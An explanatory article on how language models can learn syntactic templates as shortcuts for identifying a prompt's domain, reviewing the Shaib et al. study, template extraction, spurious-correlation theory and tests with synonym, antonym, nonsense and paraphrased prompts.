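# Syntactic shortcuts in language models and failures to generalise across domains

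## Grammar, subject areas and shortcut learning

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. People use one by typing a question or an instruction, called the prompt. If the prompt is "Where is Paris located?", the model will almost certainly answer "France". That answer is correct, but at least two rules would produce it, so it doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

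One rule uses the meaning of the words. "Where" and "located" show that the question is about a place, and Paris is a city in France. The other rule uses the grammatical pattern of the sentence. If nearly every training question of the form adverb, verb, name, verb had a country as its answer, a model could learn to respond to that pattern with the country associated with the name. It would answer correctly for Paris, Tokyo and Nairobi without using "where" or "located".

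The two rules give different answers to other questions. "How is Paris governed?" has the same grammatical pattern, so the pattern rule still gives "France", although a correct answer would describe a mayor and a council. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), the central study of the problem, reports that a trained model answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meaningless. That reply alone is weak evidence for the pattern rule, because Paris and France appear together so often that a model might answer "France" to any sentence containing "Paris". Much of the difficulty in this research is distinguishing that kind of memorisation from reliance on grammar.

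### Tags, meaning and domain

Before anyone can claim that two sentences share a pattern, they need a way to write the pattern down. Researchers use part-of-speech tags. A part-of-speech tag is a label for the grammatical class of a word, such as noun, adverb or past participle (the verb form in "has eaten"). Shaib and colleagues take theirs from spaCy, a software library for processing text, whose set they put at 57 tags. The Paris question comes out like this:

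| Word | Tag | Grammatical class |
|---|---|---|
| Where | WRB | wh-adverb |
| is | VBZ | verb, third person singular present |
| Paris | NNP | proper noun, singular |
| located | VBN | verb, past participle |

Tagging software has to look at the context as well as the word, because many words belong to more than one class. In "The pilot located Paris on the map", "located" is in the simple past tense and gets the tag VBD. Good taggers label about 97% of words correctly on standard English test text, so tagging errors are a minor problem here.

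The tag sequence WRB VBZ NNP VBN represents a sentence's grammar without its words. "How is Paris governed?" has exactly these four tags. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" matches only at the coarser level of adverb, verb, proper noun, verb, because "quickly" is a plain adverb (RB) and "sit" lacks the third-person ending. Shaib and colleagues describe the example at this coarser level. Whether two sentences count as having the same pattern therefore depends partly on how fine the tags are. A tag sequence that recurs often in a body of text is called a syntactic template, and software can extract these templates from a training set.

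Syntax is the arrangement of words by class and order, and a tag sequence records part of it. Meaning, or semantics, is the content of the question or statement. The domain is the subject area or task that a prompt belongs to, such as geography or cooking. "What food do they eat in Paris?" keeps the city but changes the domain from geography to cooking, so a good answer is "croissant". Shaib and colleagues formally describe each training example as a domain, a template and the entities involved, such as Paris and France. This description has no separate element for the request itself. The entities supply the content, and the domain has to represent most of what is being asked about them.

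A sentence's syntax carries some information about its meaning. The tag WRB covers only a handful of words ("where", "when", "how", "why"), so a sentence that opens with it probably concerns place, time, manner or reason. Shaib and colleagues concede that completely separating syntax from meaning is difficult in practice, and they use tag sequences because one sequence can plausibly fit many meanings. That seems reasonable, but an experimenter who changes the words and keeps the tags fixed is also keeping a little of the meaning fixed.

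"Domain" is hard to define for a different reason. Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey of how developers choose training data, write that a domain is "not an intrinsic attribute of a data point". It depends on how somebody has divided the whole collection. Some developers divide it by source or topic, some by similarity of content as measured by another model, and some by the effect each text has on the model in training. Each method can group the same document with different texts. Web text is a difficult case because a developer may treat a whole web crawl as one domain even though it mixes topics, genres and levels of quality.

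Whether a sentence pattern "goes with" a domain depends on how text is divided into domains. Shaib and colleagues divide it in two ways. In their experiment on synthetic data, the domain is in effect a relation, such as which country a place is in. In their tests of finished models, the domain is the task or dataset that the prompt came from.

A model still needs to connect grammar with subject matter to write well. In the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, Zewe quotes Chantal Shaib on news writing, which has "a particular style of writing" that a model has to learn along with the meaning. Recipes are full of commands and contracts are full of "shall", and a model that hadn't learned this would write both badly. The connection becomes a fault when the model relies on it to choose an answer that conflicts with the meaning of the prompt.

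### How training can tie a pattern to a task

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model receives a passage and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Nobody marks which regularities in the text matter and which are accidents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. These models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on another 100 billion tokens in "midtraining", using material chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering.

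A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Given a question, it may write more questions, as if it were completing an exam paper. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model to produce good responses to a set of example prompts. Developers' reports usually call this supervised fine-tuning.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining, including instruction tuning. Xu and colleagues distinguish it from pretraining, which relies on next-token prediction, by its use of feedback from instructions, preferences or rewards. In preference training, the model gets a better and a worse response to the same prompt and shifts towards the better one. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and the training procedure rewards the good ones, for example those that a program confirms are correct. Ettinger and colleagues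 took their main models through all of these stages, and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes much the same order for a newer open model.

Instruction tuning needs a great many prompts, and writing them one at a time is slow. Developers often take an existing dataset instead, such as tens of thousands of short messages labelled by mood, and insert each item into a prompt template, which is a fixed wording with blanks. Unlike a syntactic template, a prompt template fixes the actual words, which also fixes their part-of-speech tags.

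The best-known data of this kind are called Flan. *The Flan Collection* (2023) merged the most popular earlier public collections of instruction data and added new prompt templates. Shaib and colleagues point out that different tasks in it have different sets of wordings. For example, the prompts for Sentiment140, which asks for the mood of a tweet, do not look like the prompts for Newsroom, which asks for a summary of an article. Where the sets do not overlap, the wording alone identifies the task. In those cases, a model in training can pick the right task either by learning what the instruction means or by learning which pattern goes with which task.

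Developers still use this material. Flan makes up 5% of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, and Ettinger and colleagues describe it as "constructed from templates on benchmark data". *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study that reuses the Olmo 3 procedure, also includes Flan in post-training, with 89,981 examples in an instruction-tuning set of about 2.1 million, or roughly 4%. These shares are small, and the other training data may weaken any link Flan creates between wording and task, so its presence shows only that models have an opportunity to learn the pattern rule.

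### Shortcuts, and why test scores hide them

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in the training data but is not what makes that answer correct. A shortcut is a rule that a model learns from a spurious correlation and uses instead of the intended rule.

The usual illustration comes from image recognition. Most photographs of cows show them on grass, so grass predicts the label "cow" even though it is not part of what makes an animal a cow. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial recognition service on photographs of cows. The service labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

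Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described many failures of this sort as instances of one problem and explained why developers miss them. Developers usually shuffle a dataset and split it at random into training and test sets. If the cows stand on grass in one set, they stand on grass in the other, so a grass detector scores well on both. As a simple demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, size or position would classify these images correctly, and test images with the same arrangement would not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers broke the link between shape and corner, the network did no better than guessing, because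 it had learned to rely on position.

A random split can hide a model's failure to generalise to new settings. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from ten fixed wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of the animals in pictures taken by the same cameras on other days, and 41% in pictures from nine new cameras in the same region, where the mix of species was similar. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8% and 20%. The rate was still more than twice as high at the new cameras, so differences in background probably don't explain the whole gap.

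Larger models and better data have not solved the problem since 2018. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 vision models on objects pasted onto backgrounds less and less related to them. Every model's accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related. When the object was removed and only the background remained, six representative models still predicted the missing object 13.3% of the time, out of a thousand possible categories.

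In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of neighbouring objects rather than backgrounds, and found that recognition was 5 to 11 points worse when an object appeared beside unusual ones. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear, and more pretraining data did not reduce it. Like Geirhos and colleagues, they argue that standard benchmarks miss this because training and test images share the same patterns.

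Still, context is often good evidence. The models that Bersch and colleagues tested scored 12 to 16 points lower at recognising objects on plain backgrounds than in the original photographs. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) focus more on cues that are relevant but unreliable than on textbook spurious correlations, which have nothing to do with the right answer. For example, an umbrella may lead a model to call the weather rainy in a picture where the sun is plainly out. The grammar of a prompt seems to be a similar cue. It is usually a fair guide to the subject area, but the words should override it when they indicate a different one.

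In language, the sentence pattern corresponds to the grass and the meaning to the cow. If developers test a model on new prompts with the same wordings as the training prompts, a rule based on the pattern and a rule based on the meaning will both score perfectly. Only prompts on which the two rules give different answers can distinguish them. Researchers had already used such prompts to identify models that relied on sentence structure when judging whether one sentence follows from another. For syntactic templates and domains, the prompts need to test whether a model uses the sentence pattern to decide what the user is asking, even when the words mean something else.

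## Syntactic templates and when they mislead about a domain

To write such prompts, researchers need to know which sentence patterns recur in a body of text and which domains those patterns are associated with. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) describe a method for finding the patterns in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*. They replace every token with its part-of-speech tag, then define a syntactic template as any sequence of tags that occurs at least τ times. The researcher chooses the threshold τ to suit the amount of text. They looked for sequences of four to eight tags. For film reviews, they set the threshold by keeping the 100 most common sequences, the rarest of which occurred four times.

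### Extracting templates from text

Here are three invented sentences on unrelated subjects, with their part-of-speech tags. DT marks a determiner such as "the", JJ an adjective and NN a singular noun.

| Sentence | Tags |
|---|---|
| The old bridge crosses a wide river. | DT JJ NN VBZ DT JJ NN . |
| The new drug blocks a common enzyme. | DT JJ NN VBZ DT JJ NN . |
| This year the young striker wants a new contract. | DT NN DT JJ NN VBZ DT JJ NN . |

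Suppose the threshold is three and the length is six tags. The software moves a six-tag window along each sentence, one tag at a time, and counts every run. The full stop has its own tag, so the bridge sentence has eight tags and yields three runs: DT JJ NN VBZ DT JJ, JJ NN VBZ DT JJ NN, and NN VBZ DT JJ NN followed by the full stop. The drug sentence yields the same three runs. The striker sentence yields those three and two more that begin inside "This year". The three shared runs each occur three times, so they count as templates. The other two occur only once, so they don't.

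Searching with windows of other lengths turns up the same stretch. Across all lengths from four to eight, these sentences contain fifteen templates, all pieces of one pattern. A raw count of templates can therefore make one pattern look like many separate ones.

In real text, too, phrases that match the same template can be about very different subjects. Shaib and colleagues give the template DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN, where IN is a preposition, which matches "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" in a film review and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" in a news summary. The two phrases share only the word "a". Tagging errors can also add false matches. For example, a template that begins with a past participle matches "groaned on rusty hinges", where the verb is almost certainly in the simple past.

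In the central study, Shaib and colleagues use "template" more loosely, usually to mean the tag sequence of a whole instruction, whatever its length. For example, they took a ten-tag template from an instruction in real training data that begins "Come up with a question".

### How much model output is templated

Shaib and colleagues (2024) had nine instruction-tuned models summarise three kinds of material. They then calculated the share of texts that contained at least one six-tag template.

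| Material | Models' summaries (average) | Human summaries | Source documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 95% | 46.4% | 29.3% |
| News articles | 89.6% | 36.0% | 98.4% |
| Medical evidence | 88.3% | 83.3% | 98.5% |

For film reviews they quote a single human figure of 38%, which is the average of the last two columns. The gap between this and the models' 95% is large, but these percentages need careful interpretation. The news row shows that nearly all the human-written articles contain a template, presumably because a long text has many chances to repeat a common pattern.

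Shaib and colleagues therefore also divided the average number of templates in a text by the average number of words. For film reviews, this rate was 0.040 for the human summaries and 0.041 for those of OLMo-7B, an open model, so the gap of 97% to 46% almost disappears. Llama-3-70B still used templates far more often, at 0.151 per word. For the medical summaries, which people also write formulaically, the human rate was higher than that of seven of the nine models.

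The models compare less favourably with humans on a measure based on compression. The program gzip shortens a file by exploiting repeated strings, so a repetitive file shrinks more. It shrank the tags of the human film summaries by a factor of 5.3 and those of the models by factors of 6.1 to 6.9. Every model's output was also more compressible than the human summaries on the other two kinds of material. More random word choice made little difference to the share of templated texts, which stayed between 95.8% and 97.8% across all the settings tried for OLMo-7B on film reviews.

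*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) applies the same method to creative writing and finds that eight-tag templates vary much more in human texts than in model texts. It also raises a doubt about keeping only the 100 most common templates. This limit saves computing time but may leave some of the models' eight-tag patterns out of the lists for shorter lengths.

### Where the templates come from, and whether post-training removes them

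OLMo's developers published its pretraining data, so Shaib and colleagues could look for the templates there. They tagged a random sample of 10 billion tokens and listed the 50,000 most common six-tag sequences. They found 75% of OLMo's templates in the pretraining data, against 34% of randomly chosen sequences that were not templates. The templates also ranked much higher by frequency, with a median rank of about 338 against 9,651. (The paper's abstract gives 76% and 35%, and describes the second figure as a share of human-authored text, which does not match the account of the experiment in the body.)

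Some of that gap follows from defining a template as a frequent sequence, since a sequence that is frequent in one large body of English will usually be frequent in another. Templates taken from human writing would have made a fairer comparison. The result fits the idea that models pick up sentence patterns from pretraining, but it can't show that they copy those patterns more than a human reader of the same text would.

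Better evidence comes from when the model learned the templates. Shaib and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text more probability, at successive points in OLMo's training. At the first checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, perplexity was around 200 for text that matched the templates and around 500 for other text of the same length. OLMo had learned these patterns very early, long before any instruction tuning.

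Post-training does not seem to remove syntactic templates. All nine models in the summary tests were instruction-tuned and still produced templated text. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) measured syntactic variety as the average distance between the grammatical trees of pairs of sentences. Instruction tuning changed OLMo's syntactic variety little, and preference training lowered it.

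Newer models show a similar pattern. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared news paragraphs written by journalists, by 2023 models that had only been pretrained, and by newer instruction-tuned models such as Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. The journalists used the widest range of grammatical constructions and the newer models the narrowest. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 1% to 4% of the newer models' sentences. But the two groups of models also differ in age, size, training data and prompts, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

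The kind of variety a researcher measures also matters. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt at every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. The two main versions of the model lost 62% and 66% of their variety in meaning, while the variety of their word sequences held steady or rose. They did not measure variety in grammar, so a fall in "diversity" after post-training need not mean more repetitive syntax.

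Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, tested whether the grammar of a prompt carries over into the reply, using dialogues in which 16 Llama and Gemma models had replaced one of two human speakers. Eberstadt measured how many grammar rules, such as "a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun", each reply shared with the previous turn. Replies from all eight instruction-tuned models shared more rules with the previous turn than the human replies did.

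Instruction-tuned models overlap more with the user's grammar mostly because their replies contain more grammatical structure, not because they copy more. More structure gives more rules a chance to match. When Eberstadt held the amount of structure constant, the odds that an instruction-tuned model reused a rule were 0.60 times those of its pretrained counterpart. Three of the eight tuned models then no longer differed detectably from people, while the pretrained models had roughly twice the human odds. This finding concerns reuse within a conversation, whereas a link between a template and a domain would have to come from training.

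### Grammar that varies with the domain

A template can mislead a model about the domain only if the model has learned that different domains use different grammar. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) gives some evidence that models do learn this. The researchers gave Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of a Wikipedia article, the first 180 words of a news article, or the title of a thread from "Explain Like I'm Five", a forum for simple explanations. They had the models write the rest, then compared the result with the human original on five measures, such as reading level and the depth of each sentence's grammatical tree.

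On almost every measure, the models' text varied less than the human text, usually with fewer unusually complex cases. But the models still wrote the three kinds of text differently, and Ju and colleagues conclude that models encode differences between domains. They also suggest that models exaggerate these differences, making complex domains more complex and simple ones simpler. The individual measures only partly support this suggestion. For the large Llama model, the forum text became simpler on two of the five measures and slightly more complex on the other three.

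In the central study, Shaib and colleagues cite this work as confirming that models can learn a domain through its syntax. This slightly overstates what the experiment shows. A model that has read 256 words about a river can identify the subject from the words and could then choose the matching grammar. A separate test is needed to show that a model can infer the subject from the grammar.

### A definition and a worked example

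Shaib and colleagues call a template t spuriously predictive in a domain d when the share of prompts that have the template is significantly larger within that domain, P(t|d), than across the whole dataset, P(t). They do not set a threshold for "significantly larger".

Suppose a training set has 10,000 prompts, of which 2,000 are about geography. The template of "Where is Paris located?" occurs in 1,200 of the geography prompts and in 100 of the other 8,000.

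| | Has the template | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Other domains | 100 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 8,700 | 10,000 |

The template's frequency is P(t|d) = 1,200/2,000 = 0.60 within geography and P(t) = 1,300/10,000 = 0.13 across the whole set. It is 4.6 times as common in geography as overall, so it easily meets the definition.

To interpret a prompt, a model needs the reverse probability, P(d|t), which is the chance that a prompt with this template is about geography. Here it is 1,200/1,300, or 0.92. Without the template, the best estimate would be geography's share of the whole set, 0.20. The ratio 0.92/0.20 is again 4.6, because Bayes' rule makes P(d|t)/P(d) equal to P(t|d)/P(t).

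A template with a high ratio can still be a poor cue, however. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 prompts includes a domain of 100, and a template occurs in 60 prompts in that domain and 540 outside it. Its frequency is 0.60 within the domain and 0.06 overall, a ratio of ten. Yet only one in ten prompts with the template belongs to the domain, so P(d|t) is 0.1. The template meets the definition, but a model that relied on it to identify the domain would usually be wrong. It therefore helps to check P(d|t) as well as the ratio.

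Real templates can also be much rarer than the ones in these examples. Shaib and colleagues found 87 occurrences of the seven-tag template behind "Can you guide me on how to" in a collection of training prompts that, going by its file name, has about 50,000 entries. That is less than 0.2% of the collection. A template this rare may affect few prompts even if it identifies its source very reliably.

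### Why training rewards the cue

In next-token training, a model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is therefore close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right token and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that answers to geography prompts always begin with a place name, that other answers never do, and that the model only has to predict whether an answer will begin with one.

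If a model ignores the prompt, its best strategy is to give a place name a probability of 0.20 every time, which results in an average penalty of 0.50. If it uses only the template, it can give a place name a probability of 0.92 when the template is present and 0.09 when it is absent, since 800 of the 8,700 prompts without the template are about geography. This lowers the average penalty to 0.30, a reduction of about 40%, so training rewards the model for using the template.

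In this example, a model that understood every prompt could lower the penalty further, to near zero, and the template would then add nothing. The template helps most while the model is still poor at using the words. OLMo had learned common tag patterns by its first saved checkpoint, so models may often be able to use grammar before they can reliably understand the question, though this is an inference that none of these studies tested directly.

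The template-only model incurs a penalty of about 2.56 on each of the 100 exceptions, against 0.08 on each of the 1,200 geography prompts. Together the exceptions account for nearly three quarters of the penalty on prompts with the template, and a model can reduce that penalty only by using the words. Without the exceptions, the template would perfectly predict geography, and a model that relied on it would incur no penalty on those 1,200 prompts. This is why Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied syntax within each domain.

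### When an association is spurious

The definition measures association, and many associations are legitimate. Questions about places tend to begin with "where", so the word is far more common in geography prompts than elsewhere. A model that associates "where" with places is using English correctly.

Researchers disagree about which correlations count as spurious. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strictest view, that in language understanding every simple correlation between a single feature and the answer is spurious, because meaning comes from words in combination and no single word should reveal the answer. By that standard, "where" is as suspect as any template. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) describes two looser definitions also in use, one covering features that correlate with the answer for no apparent reason and the other covering features that work on particular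 examples but not in general.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to the strict view with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers tend to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, so only "pizza" is a spurious cue. This test is called counterfactual invariance, which means that the right answer stays the same when only the feature changes. A cue must be associated with the answer to be spurious in this sense, but association alone is not enough.

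Eisenstein also explains that such cues tend to break because frequencies shift easily from one body of text to another, while the meanings of words seldom change. In a toy example, reviews are about either pizza or sushi, in equal numbers, and half of all reviews are positive. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly pizza goes with praise, so a review that mentions "pizza" has a (1 + α)/2 chance of being positive. With α at 0.6, the chance is 80%. Among reviewers who dislike pizza, α might be −0.6, and the chance falls to 20%. A model that had learned from the first group to rely on "pizza" would usually be wrong about the second, even though "amazing" means the same thing in both.

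The same test works on the Paris question. Shaib and colleagues reword "Where is Paris located?" as "Can you tell me where to find Paris?", which changes the template, but the answer is still France. The template is therefore a spurious cue. Readers do have to use the word "where", because replacing it can change the answer. "Where did Marie Curie die?" and "How did Marie Curie die?" have identical tags, but the first answer is a sanatorium in the French Alps and the second is aplastic anaemia.

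The word "where" is not enough by itself to identify a question about geography. For example, "Where does this argument go wrong?" has nothing to do with geography. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers should distinguish irrelevant features from those that are necessary but not sufficient. Punctuation is irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so a model should ignore it. Negation is necessary but not sufficient, because "not" matters a great deal but its effect depends on the rest of the sentence. A template contains both kinds of feature. Its WRB tag partly reflects a question word that the reader needs, while the order of the remaining tags is mostly irrelevant to the answer.

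Some cues that fail Eisenstein's test may also be tolerable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that a non-causal correlation can be stable. Tides correlate with the amount of light at night because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not change the light, but the correlation will last as long as the moon does, so someone could sensibly use it. Similarly, relying on a template would do no harm if it went with geography in every prompt a model ever received.

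Comparing frequencies is therefore not enough to show that a template misleads a model. First, the right answer must stay the same when the template changes but the meaning does not, which Eisenstein argues can be judged only with knowledge of the language and the task. Second, the association must fail for some prompts that people might write, such as "How is Paris governed?" Third, the model must follow the template in those cases. Researchers cannot determine this from counts of the training data, so they compare a model's answers to several wordings of the same prompt.

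### Which of two cues a model learns

Even if a template and the meaning of the words predict the answer equally well in training, a model may rely more on one than the other. An experiment on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, tested this kind of choice with two other features: the language of a passage and whether it contained code. Researchers trained the model to separate computer code with Spanish text from English prose, so either feature was enough to identify the class. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language, putting the Spanish prose in the same class as the code with Spanish text and the English code in the same class as the English prose.

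The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including emotional tone, passive voice, the use of questions and whether the passage contained a lie. They trained on 663 pairs of features, each in both possible combinations. They then gave every feature a single number, its feature strength. If features A and B have strengths s(A) and s(B), the model's average preference for following A on the conflicting passages, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds, should be about s(A) − s(B). For example, if language had a strength of 6 and code a strength of 2 (invented figures), the difference of 4 would mean odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of language.

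The researchers estimated the features' strengths with one pair left out, then used them to predict which feature in that pair training would favour. The predictions were right 92.4% of the time when training adjusted the whole model and 96.5% of the time for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity while the model stays fixed. Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest, while lying, harmful advice and flattery were among the weakest. A model trained on data in which a weak feature always accompanies a strong one will therefore tend to learn the strong one, even if the developer intended the weak one.

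A feature's strength does not fully explain whether a model learns to use it. The model learned to sort by mood when confident passages were happy and hedged passages were sad, but by confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. They could not work out what decides such cases. Naming the feature to use in the training prompt usually moved the fully trained model towards it, but hardly changed the probes.

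The researchers also added passages that broke the link between the two features, and labelled them according to the weaker feature. The effect depended on the number of these passages, not their share of the data. If the same holds for templates, the 100 exceptions in the geography example would have much the same effect in a training set ten times as large.

That assumption is very uncertain. The experiment used sorting tasks, where a model chooses between two labels, and most of it used a single small model. An automated research system did much of the work, and nobody reviewed its code in detail. Some of the 37 features were grammatical, but none was a specific sequence of tags, so the experiment did not measure how strong a syntactic template is. Language probably prevailed over code because it leaves traces in nearly every word of a passage. A template can appear only in the few words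 of a prompt, and those words also carry the meaning that competes with it.

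## Tests with synonyms, antonyms, nonsense words and paraphrases

Shaib and colleagues test whether a model relies on a template by giving it five wordings of the same prompt. The five wordings below are for the relation "country" and come from their synthetic experiment, in which each sentence links two entities, such as Paris and France. The model receives the sentence up to the gap and must supply the second entity.

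| Wording | Prompt for the pair Paris and France | Tags | Intended meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXACT | Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with … | As in training | As in training |
| SYNONYM | Paris is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to … | Same | Same |
| ANTONYM | Paris is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with … | Same | Opposite |
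| DISFLUENT | Paris operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under … | Same | None |
| PARAPHRASE | One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between Paris and … | Different | Same |

The first four wordings have the tag sequence VBZ RB VBN TO VB DT JJ NN IN between the two entities, where TO marks the "to" of an infinitive and VB the base form of a verb. None of the wordings mentions a country. Shaib and colleagues chose neutral phrases because one like "is located in" would reveal the domain. "Fashion" would also complete the EXACT sentence sensibly, and "France" is the expected answer only because of the training data.

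### What a correct answer to each wording shows

A model that answers EXACT correctly has learned something from the training sentences, but it may have memorised them word for word. SYNONYM tests for this memorisation. A model that still answers "France" when "fundamental association" becomes "significant connection" has learned more than one string of words. It could be using either the meaning or the grammar, since the synonyms preserve both.

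ANTONYM and DISFLUENT keep the grammar but remove the reason to answer "France". A model that follows the meaning should stop giving that answer, while one that follows the template should keep giving it. PARAPHRASE keeps the meaning but changes the grammar, so a model that follows the template should fail.

A model that has only memorised that Paris goes with France would answer "France" to all five. To detect this, Shaib and colleagues put the same entity pair into a template from another domain. In the template for "genre", a relation that normally concerns creative works, the prompt becomes "Paris — in the most straightforward terms — evidently shares an established relationship with …". A model that has memorised the pair should still answer "France", while one that has learned to expect a country after the country template should do worse, because this template goes with genres.

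A test item is in-domain when it uses its own domain's template and cross-domain when it uses another domain's. Nonsense sentences have no subject area, so for DISFLUENT the two labels describe only where the tag sequence came from.

### Six behaviour profiles

Shaib and colleagues score five wordings both in-domain and cross-domain, and use the ten scores to distinguish six kinds of behaviour. The five middle columns of this table give the expected in-domain scores.

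| Behaviour | EXACT | SYNONYM | PARAPHRASE | ANTONYM | DISFLUENT | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to learn the task | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | All low |
| Correct learning | High | High | High | Low | Low | Same as in-domain |
| Memorised entity pairs | High | High | High | High | High | All high |
| Memorised prompts | High | Low | Low | Low | Low | Not needed |
| Word-domain cue | High | High | — | Low | Low | All low |
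| Syntax-domain cue | High | High | — | High | High | All low |

A model with a word-domain cue has learned to associate certain words, or their close synonyms, with countries. Only its ANTONYM and DISFLUENT scores distinguish it from a model with a syntax-domain cue. A model that has memorised entity pairs and a model with a syntax-domain cue have similar in-domain scores, and only their cross-domain scores distinguish them.

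The dashes mark scores that Shaib and colleagues leave out when they describe the two cues in words. A model that relies on the template should do badly on PARAPHRASE, because the template is gone. The score of a model that relies on words would depend on how many of the trained words remain. The country paraphrase keeps "fundamental association", so such a model might well answer correctly. If so, PARAPHRASE would be another way to tell the two cues apart.

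Real models may not fit any row. No row covers a high ANTONYM score with a low DISFLUENT score, the combination that Shaib and colleagues' own synthetic experiment produced. They also set no threshold for "high" or "low". A model may also handle some facts differently from others, for example by recalling famous pairs from memory and using the template for obscure ones. Its average scores would then fall between two profiles.

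### The reliance score

Shaib and colleagues also define a single score for each domain. Write p⁺ for a prompt that preserves the meaning (EXACT or SYNONYM) and p⁻ for one that breaks it (ANTONYM or DISFLUENT). M(e | p) is the probability that the model gives the correct entity e after prompt p. The score for domain d is

R(d) = average of M(e | p⁻) + average of M(e | p⁺)

where both averages run over the prompts and entity pairs in the domain. The score can range from 0 to 2. Shaib and colleagues call it a "risk", which is confusing, because in machine learning that word usually means expected error and here a higher value means more correct answers. PARAPHRASE does not enter the score at all.

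They then state two necessary conditions for syntax-domain reliance. The model must perform well on the meaning-preserving prompts, and it must show a large gap between its in-domain and cross-domain scores. By this definition, a model that fails either condition is not relying on the cue, but a model could meet both for another reason.

Some invented figures show how that can happen. The "mixed" model has memorised half of its entity pairs and uses a syntax cue for the rest.

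| Behaviour | In-domain: preserving + breaking | Cross-domain: preserving + breaking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct learning | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0 |
| Memorised entity pairs | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0 |
| Word-domain cue | 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Syntax-domain cue | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Mixed | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.8 |

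The gap correctly rules out the first two models. But the word-cue model and the mixed model both score 0.9 on meaning-preserving prompts and have a gap of 0.8, so they meet the two conditions equally well, even though the word-cue model doesn't use syntax. The in-domain sum is no better a guide, because it is 1.0 for both the word cue and correct learning.

Adding the two probabilities discards the information that separates these cases. The gap for meaning-breaking prompts alone is 0 for the word cue, 0.4 for the mixed model and 0.8 for the pure syntax cue. When testing finished models, Shaib and colleagues set a stricter requirement of high in-domain performance on both classes of prompt and a large cross-domain drop. This excludes the word cue but still averages ANTONYM with DISFLUENT, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would look the same as two scores of 0.5. The full set of scores is therefore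 a better basis for a diagnosis than the sum.

### Antonyms that keep the meaning

All of this depends on the ANTONYM prompt changing the meaning, but the published prompt for "country" mostly preserves it. "Lack" reverses "have" and "detachment" reverses "association", so the reversals roughly cancel. If Paris lacks a detachment from France, it has some attachment to France.

"Lack" is what *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) calls an implicit negation, a word that is negative in itself, without "not". Combining a negation with an antonym is a common way to preserve meaning. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026), a study of toxic-comment detection software, relies on the same equivalence when it replaces "not" and the word it affects with that word's antonym, as one might turn "not good" into "bad".

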